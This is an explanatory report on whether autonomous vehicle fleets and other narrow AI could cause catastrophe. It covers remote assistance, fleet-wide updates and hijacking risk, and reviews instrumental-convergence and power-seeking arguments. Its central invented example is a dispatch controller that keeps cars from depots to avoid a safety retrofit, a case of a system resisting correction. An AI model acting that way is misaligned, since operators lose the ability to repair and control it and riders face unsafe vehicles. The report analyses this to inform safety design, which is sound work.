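# Could Autonomous Vehicle Fleets and Other Narrow AI Systems Cause a Catastrophe?

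## The question, the terms and how a vehicle fleet is controlled

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that software steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody at the controls. Companies in the United States and China now run such vehicles as taxis, called robotaxis, and the largest American operator, Alphabet's Waymo, has several thousand of them. All the cars of one company run much the same driving software, and the company can update them or take them off the road together. The software is a form of narrow AI, meaning that it can do only one kind of task, in this case driving. Most writing about AI and catastrophe concerns general systems, which can reason about almost any subject. A fleet's software is far more limited, but it controls thousands of heavy machines on public streets, all linked to a single operator. Could such a fleet, or another narrow system as widespread, kill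 millions of people or even end the human species if its software became far more capable than it is today?

Informed people disagree about this, and about whether it deserves attention. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found opposite recommendations in the literature. Some researchers want catastrophe from artificial superintelligence to be a major research priority, while others would spend first on peripheral systems and "savant software", programs with great skill at one task. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who once advised the US road safety regulator, fits neither group. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings complained of "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". General-purpose models have improved greatly since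 then, but Cummings's concerns about cars were coding errors that go unnoticed until the wrong conditions arise and cars that block a street when they stop, neither of which requires an intelligent machine.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "catastrophic risk". Some who apply the term to self-driving cars are thinking of hackers, others of a bad software release, and others of a machine that works against its makers, and the death tolls they have in mind may differ by a factor of a thousand. Chin also remarks that writers on extinction from AI tend to be vague about the steps between present systems and the disaster. Writers on self-driving cars have less excuse to be vague, because much of the machinery can be inspected.

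### Terms and thresholds

A narrow system is an AI system that can act well in only one domain, such as driving, however skilled it is there. A fleet is a large number of machines that run the same software and that one operator can update or command. This definition covers autonomous taxis and also Tesla's millions of privately owned cars, which receive their software from the company but need a person to supervise the driving.

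This report distinguishes three sizes of harm. A mass-casualty event kills thousands of people, although emergency planners often use the phrase for any accident that overwhelms local hospitals. A catastrophe, following Chin, causes several million deaths or severely disrupts the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, but some writers reserve "global catastrophe" for extinction or the end of civilisation, which would exclude an event that killed five million people.

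The number of people each car would have to kill shows how far apart these levels are. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. For those cars to kill three million people by running into them, each would have to kill almost 670. A mass-casualty event would take roughly one death per car. With a fleet of a million, a catastrophe would take three deaths per car, which is horrible but no longer absurd. These figures leave out indirect deaths, such as those that occur because ambulances cannot get through or food does not arrive. At present fleet sizes, any case for a catastrophe would have to rest mostly on indirect deaths. The figures also leave out the second half of Chin's definition, "severe disruption", which has no numerical threshold. A fleet might conceivably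 cause such disruption while killing few people directly.

### The parts of the control system

Driving starts with a computer in the car, which receives data from cameras and other sensors. In many designs these include lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The computer works out what is around the vehicle, predicts how those things will move and picks a path. Its world model is whatever representation of the surroundings it uses for those predictions. Its action space, the set of actions it can take, is small: steer, brake, accelerate, signal and request help.

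Engineers produce most of this behaviour by training neural networks rather than writing it by hand. Tesla trains an "end-to-end neural network" on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, also trains its fleet in a simulator that can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. Where training works by trial and error, a formula called the reward function scores the software's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Every car then receives a copy of the trained software, so a mistake in the training is present in the entire fleet from the first day, although it appears only in cars that meet the conditions that trigger it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many machines fail together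 because they share a fault.

A central service sends the cars where they are needed. When a passenger books a ride in an app, the company's servers choose a car and give it a pickup point and a destination, and the software on board does the driving. The company also sets the limits within which its cars may drive, and it can change them for the whole fleet in a short time. In the spring of 2026, Waymo had to deal with a fault in its cars. On faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). While Waymo worked on a repair, it tightened its weather limits and revised its maps. All 3,791 affected vehicles had the interim change by 20 April, according to the recall notice *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*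 (2026).

When the software cannot handle a situation, the car sends a question to a person, which is called remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests, and the driving system may use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

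Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned seven of them, and their answers appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that it designed its system so that nobody, whether employee or intruder, can do this (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

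Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the distinction between advising and driving is mostly an evasion. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argued that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the important question is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe as a pair. In one case that supports this view, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The software could have rejected the advice but followed it.

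An assistant deals with individual cars, so this layer affects the whole fleet mainly when there are too few assistants. If hundreds of cars request help within the same few minutes, most of them have to wait. Cyprus Mail reported that this happened to Waymo during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

Software updates, by contrast, are designed to reach every car. In June 2026 Waymo had to stop its cars from entering closed freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed. It began sending out new software on 16 June and put its cars back on freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, none of which needed a new part. This is a safety advantage over human drivers, who can't be retrained that quickly. But a faulty or malicious update would reach the cars just as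 fast.

Quick repairs also do not always work. In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The federal regulator is also examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

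The last part of the system is a fallback for when a car cannot continue or cannot reach an assistant in time. The car then aims for what engineers call a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over and staying put. An Aurora truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Each vehicle does this for itself, but a common cause can make many vehicles stop together. In March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Stopping is usually the right choice for a single car in trouble, but it is less clearly right when several hundred cars do it in one district on one evening.

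Some of these parts would give someone who wanted to misuse a fleet much more control than others. According to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey's letter to the companies warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". If Waymo's description of its system is accurate, people who seized such a centre could only send advice to cars that requested it, and the software might reject that advice. This would be a nuisance, and dangerous around a school bus, but they would not be driving thousands of cars. A single intrusion could reach the entire fleet through the update channel or the central service. Outsiders know little about how well the companies guard these, partly because some details are confidential. Aurora, for example, told the senator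 that parts of its cybersecurity design are proprietary.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo's fleet of 4,488 vehicles is up from about 3,000 in February 2026 and a little over 2,500 at the end of 2025. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. With a month to go, Waymo looked far from that goal.

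Tesla's robotaxis are harder to count. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 of them in Texas's public register on 11 November 2026, up from 739 a month earlier and five more than Waymo had in the state. The register lists the vehicles Tesla may run without a driver in Texas, but it does not show how many are carrying passengers or whether a safety monitor sits inside.

Recent figures for Apollo Go give distance driven rather than fleet size. The service had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results. Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving over four million miles a week in February, or around 300 kilometres per car per day. At that rate, Apollo Go would need about 1,200 cars to cover its distance, though the true number may well be higher, since traffic in Chinese cities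 may be slower.

Amazon-owned Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A current vehicle count is missing here too. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that the federal exemption allowing Zoox to charge for rides in a car without a steering wheel caps it at 2,500 vehicles a year, but the number on the road can't be inferred from that cap. Without a steering wheel, passengers have no means of taking over.

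All of these fleets are small compared with the hundreds of millions of cars that people drive themselves, but they may not stay small. The investment bank Morgan Stanley has estimated that China alone could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times. Most of the worrying scenarios require fleets of roughly that size.

### Two meanings of "far more capable"

A far more capable driving system could just be a better driver, with the same action space. It would have fewer collisions, cope with snow and floods, read a police officer's hand signals correctly and manage in a city it had never seen. Similarly, chess programs have long been stronger than any human player but can still only play chess.

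Or the system could become able to do more kinds of things, such as holding a conversation, writing software, making plans that run over months, or predicting what the company's own engineers will do next. Its action space would grow, and its world model would include the people who run the fleet as well as the people crossing the road. Such a system would no longer be narrow, so a worry about it would be a worry about general AI that controls vehicles.

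The choice between these readings changes which dangers are plausible. Chin separates hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. Better driving should reduce hazards of incompetence. It does little against a hijacker, who would gain a more useful weapon, and it may increase dependence, since people will buy more rides from a service that works. Neither of those dangers requires the software to have aims of its own. But to resist its operators, a system would presumably have to represent them and have some means of affecting what they do, and a better sense of when to brake provides neither. One of the main disputes is whether training for ever better driving would also produce that wider understanding.

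### Five routes to harm

People often run together five ways in which a fleet might do great harm:

- Hijacking: criminals, a hostile state or an insider take control of the fleet and use it as a weapon, or switch it off.
- A shared fault: one error in the software, the maps or an update makes a large part of the fleet fail together, though nobody meant any harm.
- Coordination that people cannot follow: the cars adjust to one another, by messages or by learned habits, with no person in between, and their joint behaviour is something that nobody designed or can correct in time.
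- Pursuit of an objective against the operators: the software resists correction or shutdown because these would interfere with what training has taught it to achieve.
- Dependence: society lets its other means of moving people and goods decay, so that a long stoppage does the damage by itself, whatever caused it.

Shared faults are the best documented of these risks, because regulators publish recalls and stalled cars are hard to hide. But that record comes from fleets of a few thousand vehicles in cities full of human drivers, so we can't tell from it what a million autonomous cars would do. For hijacking, security breaches can show that a way in exists, but the size of the harm has to be estimated with models. Those estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions about how many cars an attacker could reach and how long the attack would last.

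Researchers can study coordination in controlled experiments by letting learning programs interact and observing what develops. Automated trading offers a comparison, since trading programs have reacted to one another for years. The case that a system would turn against its operators rests mainly on theory, especially instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any final goal. Researchers can test parts of that argument on small driving systems, but good behaviour in a small system is weak evidence about a far more capable one. The evidence on dependence comes from modelling and history. Past interruptions of transport show how long a city can cope, but in nearly all of them car owners could still drive.

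## The argument that any goal gives a system reasons to resist control

The argument that software might come to work against its operators began with a narrow system, a robot that plays chess. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. Whatever its goal, such a system will tend to protect itself, keep its goal from being changed and acquire resources.

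### From the chess robot to the fleet

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained why a robot built to play chess would protect itself. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so it would place very little value on any action that lets this happen. Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and that "very smart people" still argued against it. But the reasoning assumes that the system can model the future effects of its actions at least to some extent. A chess program that represents only the board can't do this outside the game, however well it plays.

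The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed it for a wide range of goals and situations rather than all of them, and was more careful than Omohundro about self-preservation. The argument for self-preservation needs a goal that extends some way into the future, because only then does it help for the agent to still be around. Software that can copy itself may also have no need to preserve any particular machine. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

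Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a shorter example of a robot on an errand. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his 2019 book as saying that the robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Nobody has to build in self-preservation, because the robot must keep working to finish the errand. In an online debate in 2019, Russell described a simple mathematical version. The robot scores only for fetching coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is then part of the best solution, however unlikely the person is to interfere. This result assumes that pressing the button has no drawback for the robot. If pressing it delays the coffee, the best choice depends on how the delay compares with the risk of being switched off.

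Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

- The system predicts the results of its actions and chooses whatever scores best against some goal.
- The score depends on events some way into the future.
- Someone may switch the system off, alter it or take away its resources, and this would lower the score.
- The system's predictions take that possibility into account.
- The system has an action available that makes the interruption less likely.
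- By the same score, that action costs less than the interruption it prevents.

If all six premises are true, the system resists control. It has a "reason" to resist only in the sense that resisting scores higher than not resisting. None of the premises requires the system to feel fear or hostility.

In a robotaxi company, the argument applies better to the central dispatch service than to the software in each car, which only needs to plan a short way ahead to change lanes. Suppose the company trains a controller to send cars where they are needed and rewards it with one point per completed trip. The controller earns fewer points when cars are parked or when the service area shrinks after a flood. Switching off a single car makes little difference because another car can take the ride, but a recall of hundreds of cars makes a large one. An update that changed the reward function, for instance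 by deducting points for hard braking, might also matter a great deal if the controller could predict that the change would lead to fewer trips.

This reward function does not include the condition of the brakes, so worn brakes would lower the controller's score only once they led to lost trips. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Russell's general warning that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

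### A fleet that avoids its own repairs

An invented example shows what must be true for the argument to hold. A fleet has 1,000 cars, and each makes 20 trips a day. Engineers want to fit a safety part to 500 of them, which would take those cars off the road for ten days. The controller decides where idle cars wait, so it could keep them away from the depots where the mechanics work. The detours would reduce the fleet's total by 12,000 trips, all on the first day. For now, the example assumes that this would prevent the entire retrofit.

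| Controller | Trips it expects to lose by complying | Trips it expects to lose by avoiding depots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one day | 10,000 | 12,000 | Complies |
| Counts ten days | 100,000 | 12,000 | Avoids the retrofit |
| Counts ten days, cannot keep cars from depots | 100,000 | No such option | Complies |
| Counts ten days, cannot predict the retrofit | 0 | 12,000 | Complies |

The controllers in the first two rows have the same goal and abilities, and differ only in how far ahead they count. Over one day, the retrofit loses 10,000 trips (500 cars times 20) and avoiding it loses 12,000, so a controller that counts one day sends the cars in for repairs. Over ten days the retrofit loses 100,000 trips, so avoiding it saves 88,000. The two losses are equal at 1.2 days, so a controller that counts two full days avoids the retrofit. If it instead discounts the future gradually,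 with each day counting for a fixed fraction of the day before, it avoids the retrofit when that fraction is above about one-sixth. Over ten days, evasion saves trips on average if it has more than a 12% chance of working.

Now suppose a separate system handles maintenance calls, and the controller can neither cancel them nor move a car that has received one. The retrofit still means 100,000 fewer trips, and the score would still be higher without it. But the controller has no way to prevent the retrofit, so the incentive cannot affect what it does.

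In the next case, the controller can again keep cars away from the depots, but its predictions leave out the retrofit. It predicts 200,000 trips over the next ten days if it runs the cars normally and 188,000 if it keeps them away from the depots. It therefore runs them normally, and the mechanics find the cars where they expect them.

So the argument applies only if three conditions hold together: the system plans far enough ahead that an interruption would set back its goal more than preventing the interruption would, its world model includes the operators and what they may do, and it can take an action that affects them. Removing any one condition stops the resistance. That is encouraging for engineers, although two of the conditions are easier to meet than they sound.

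The world model can be very crude. If the company had trained its controller through many earlier retrofits, training could have reinforced any behavior that kept cars away from depots, because those runs scored better. The controller would then avoid depots while representing mechanics and the company only through their effect on the number of cars. But this behavior depends on past experience, so it would give no protection against a measure the operators had never used.

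The action can also be ordinary. A controller that cannot refuse a maintenance call might still keep a car out of the depot by assigning it another passenger whenever a place there comes free. Engineers who want to remove the action therefore have to find the indirect ways a controller could avoid maintenance.

The example also leaves out how people would respond. If the company noticed the controller avoiding the retrofit and stopped all 1,000 cars for five days, the fleet would lose 112,000 trips, more than it would lose to the retrofit. A controller that predicted this response would comply. Better foresight can therefore lead a controller to comply as well as to resist, but it favors compliance only while the company is likely to notice resistance. Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal may stop when the situation changes.

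### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

The retrofit is one example with convenient numbers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something about goals in general. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of learning by reward. In each of a finite set of states, an agent takes an action that leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average.

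They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

R is a reward function, and V\* is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect under it, starting from *s*. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

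The theorems concern how many goals favour more power, and they don't establish that every goal does. The method is to take a reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. Suppose an agent must choose between a path that leads to shutdown and a path that leads to three places where it could stay for good. The four endings have different rewards, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest one in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay switched on. With a thousand endings, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where dying at once closes off thousands of possible futures. Most reward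 functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, although most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

The shutdown result assumes all three conditions from the retrofit example. First, the agent maximises its long-run average reward. If γ were 0 instead, only the next state's reward would count, and neither branch of a fork would have an advantage if rewards were drawn at random from the same distribution for every state. Second, an optimal policy takes account of everything in its environment, including the possibility of shutdown. Third, the agent must have a path that avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Their work is good evidence that the incentive is common where these conditions hold, but it doesn't help determine whether a real fleet meets them.

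The paper lists other limits. Real tasks are usually only partly observable, learned policies are rarely optimal, and the results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Seeking power is also not always the best way to reach a goal. In one environment in the appendix, the action that leads to more power is a detour for most reward functions.

Later work tried to get closer to the systems that engineers train. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As a caution, the same paper cites Turner's argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. A controller rewarded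 in training for completed trips might have a collection of habits that once produced trips, and never do the calculation in the retrofit example.

Knowing a fleet's actual goal is more useful than having results about most possible goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that an instrumental goal might help with most final goals and still be irrelevant to those that future systems have. A company knows what its reward function counts, even if it can't be sure what the trained system has learned from it. Its engineers can therefore work out directly whether a recall would lower the score, as in the retrofit example.

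### Does the argument need a drive to dominate?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one. Even some intelligent animals, such as female orangutans, do not seek dominance.

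In the online debate that followed the article, Russell answered with the example of the coffee robot and its button. Even though the robot has no hatred, love of power or survival instinct, pressing the button is still the best way to get the coffee. LeCun and Zador may be right about evolution, but the argument does not depend on an evolved instinct. The same is true of the retrofit, where the controller's only aim is to complete trips.

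LeCun had stronger replies in the debate itself. He argued that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour.

The point about the finished errand does not apply well to a fleet, because a dispatcher's task never ends. Every completed trip frees a car for the next one. A company could create the harmless one-day controller in the example by giving it a new objective each day that ignores everything after midnight. But that controller would plan badly for the next day's demand, so the company has commercial reasons to want a longer planning horizon.

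The point about safeguards is stronger for a fleet than for a general system, because a narrow system has a short list of actions and engineers can check which ones interfere with maintenance. They can also penalize interference. In the example, avoiding the retrofit saves 88,000 trips, or 176 for each of the 500 cars, so a penalty of 200 trips for every car that misses its appointment would make compliance the better choice. Nobody could write out such a list for a system that can use the internet, write software and persuade people. Even for a fleet, the penalty covers only the kinds of evasion that the company can detect. For example, a car that is always carrying a passenger when its appointment comes up might not be counted as missing it.

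### Two senses of intelligence

Bostrom's paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is true, we can't assume that a very intelligent system would have decent aims. Müller and Cannon think that the usual case for existential risk misuses this thesis. The first premise of that case is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means a general ability like that of human beings, only greater, while in the second it means skill at finding the means to a given end. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

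Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not fix the argument. A system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up a bad one. A system with purely instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous, because it would not look beyond its task. Go programs, for example, are already superhuman but do nothing except play Go. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear it suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why it would be capable of the first realisation but not the second.

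The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. On his account, a superintelligent system could consider whether another goal would be better than its own, but it could judge "better" only by its present goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips, which it almost never would.

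Häggström admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Bales and colleagues reply more simply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of an intelligent agent, so machines might too.

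Moral reflection offers no protection when the system is narrow, because a dispatcher that cannot represent suffering will not reconsider its trip count on account of it. But Häggström's reply does not apply to narrow systems either. It relies on superintelligence, which by definition includes every human cognitive ability, so the machine can have any thought a person can. A narrow system lacks most of those abilities. Müller and Cannon's question about how a program would come to look beyond its task is therefore harder to answer for a fleet than for a general system.

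*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) takes this objection further. It argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it makes no sense to suppose that a chess program with enough computing power would start looking for ways to win outside that space. This seems right for chess programs, and it counts heavily against Omohundro's original example, because a chess robot that steals resources must already have a world model and an action space that chess does not require.

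A fleet controller is different because its search space covers part of the physical world and may already include depots, out-of-service cars and the time until they return. In the retrofit example, the controller stays within the space its designers gave it, since its job is to decide where idle cars wait. The objection makes it very unlikely that such a controller would bribe an official or copy itself to another company's servers, but it does not rule out the controller keeping cars away from the mechanics. Müller and Cannon similarly conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

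### From resisting a repair to a catastrophe

The most detailed recent criticism is Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which accepts that power is useful but separates three claims that are often given the same name. The weakest is that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue these things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they were sure of escaping, because they also care about other things. Thorstad concludes that the existing defences do not establish the strongest claim, which the argument for existential catastrophe needs.

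One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. This explains why a system already pursuing a catastrophic aim would be hard to stop, but not why it would have such an aim.

The second concerns how the theorem counts options. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this works, and engineers have an easy way to retire a dangerous system, or a capable system would treat all those states as much the same, and we can predict little about what it would do from the number of states.

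Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of rewards. A person who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, and most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour one of the crimes. This does not mean the person came close to committing one, because upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training does the same for machines.

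Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that designers try to choose good reward functions, but answered that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Krakovna and Kramár's result is a more direct response because it considers only goals that fit the training, though Thorstad expects the objections to apply to such extensions too. Thorstad seems to be right about the theorem itself, since counting shuffled rewards does not show how likely any real system is to resist shutdown. But this leaves the probability unknown and does not show that it is low.

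The objection to shuffling is much weaker for a fleet, because the retrofit example starts from a particular goal that a company might plausibly choose and does not depend on what most goals would favour. Thorstad's argument about flawed objectives is also weaker for a narrow system. Thorstad asked a language model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may be able to fill in what its instructions leave out. A fleet controller that has learned only from trips and traffic lacks that knowledge, so it probably won't make up for what its reward function omits.

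Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree, however, weakens the argument much more for a fleet than for a general system. With 1,000 cars making 20 trips each, the controller can complete at most 20,000 trips a day. Once every car is running, more power brings no more trips unless the controller can acquire more cars, and none of its available actions lets it buy or build one. Completed trips also require passengers, so a controller that killed its customers would lower its own score unless a flaw in the reward function let empty cars earn points.

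Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal might acquire resources indefinitely. If its only aim is to make 32 paperclips, it might use the extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. This argument holds only if acquiring more resources has no downside for the agent and it has some means of getting them. Bostrom also says that agents without easy ways to acquire and use resources may often find it not worth the effort. A general system might find such ways for itself. A dispatcher that can only move cars around a city could cause deaths by keeping 500 of them running with a known safety defect, but the instrumental argument doesn't show how it could cause several million.

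## Whether a far more capable driving system would stay narrow

The dispatcher in the retrofit example can do little harm because it can only move cars, but that limit holds only while the system stays narrow. If driving well requires a broad understanding of the world, training for better driving might eventually produce one, though people have argued about this for years. Companies have now begun to build driving software from models that already have a broad understanding, which raises the same worry even if driving training would never produce one.

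### Does driving require general intelligence?

Most driving is routine, and the hard part is handling unusual situations. The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* asks whether a car that can go anywhere without supervision would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the range of abilities a person has. People might box the car in and force it off the road, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. The car might also encounter a sinkhole or a landslide. The post argues that a car that only follows rules would handle such situations much worse than a human driver. A driver may draw on almost any kind of knowledge to decide whether a man in a high-visibility vest really works for the highway department.

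But a car can be useful without answering every such question. It can stop, keep its doors locked and call for help, and human drivers get robbed too. The list is a good argument that perfect driving would require general intelligence, but a much weaker argument that acceptable driving would.

The difficulty of driving has also been used to argue that general AI was far away. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reasoned that any system with human-level general intelligence could certainly drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that general AI would take at least that long. Brooks did not claim that a driverless car needs general intelligence, and he corrected readers who thought he had.

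Brooks was right to expect no Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. But he also said that a real autonomous taxi must have no safety driver, take paying members of the public where they choose, and share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo's cars meet those conditions, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The longer forecast concerned cars that can drive on any road at any time, and Waymo's still keep to areas the company has mapped.

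Brooks's assumption that general ability includes driving now looks like the weakest part of his argument. Models that can discuss almost any subject arrived before a car that can drive anywhere, and Waymo finds such models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a vehicle by themselves. Waymo's record also suggests that driving doesn't require much general ability. But its cars still rely on human remote assistants, so Waymo hasn't shown that software alone could manage without general intelligence.

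A more capable driving system may have little left to improve in ordinary traffic. Waymo reports that, over more than 170 million miles up to the end of 2025, its cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the kind of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. A car that never crashed could remove at most another 18% of the human total, and other drivers presumably cause some of those crashes. The larger gains are in unusual situations where a wider understanding would help, such as the floods, freeway construction zones and stopped school buses that got Waymo into trouble with regulators. So a system that stays narrow may never become far more capable in any sense that matters here, and a company that wants to go much further has a reason to widen it.

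### What companies gain from a broader system

Wayve, a British company, builds its driving software as a single large neural network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that performance improves as the AI becomes more general. He expects that learning to handle objects will make the system a better driver, and vice versa. Kendall has a commercial interest in this view, because Wayve plans to license its software to robot makers as well as car makers. But Tesla is also adapting the model that drives its cars for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

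Most of this breadth would not help a system resist its operators. A robot that can stack crates has gained a physical skill. According to a release published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, Wayve's software has driven in more than 500 cities without special tuning for any of them, which makes it a more versatile driver. Neither achievement involves learning about the company that runs the fleet.

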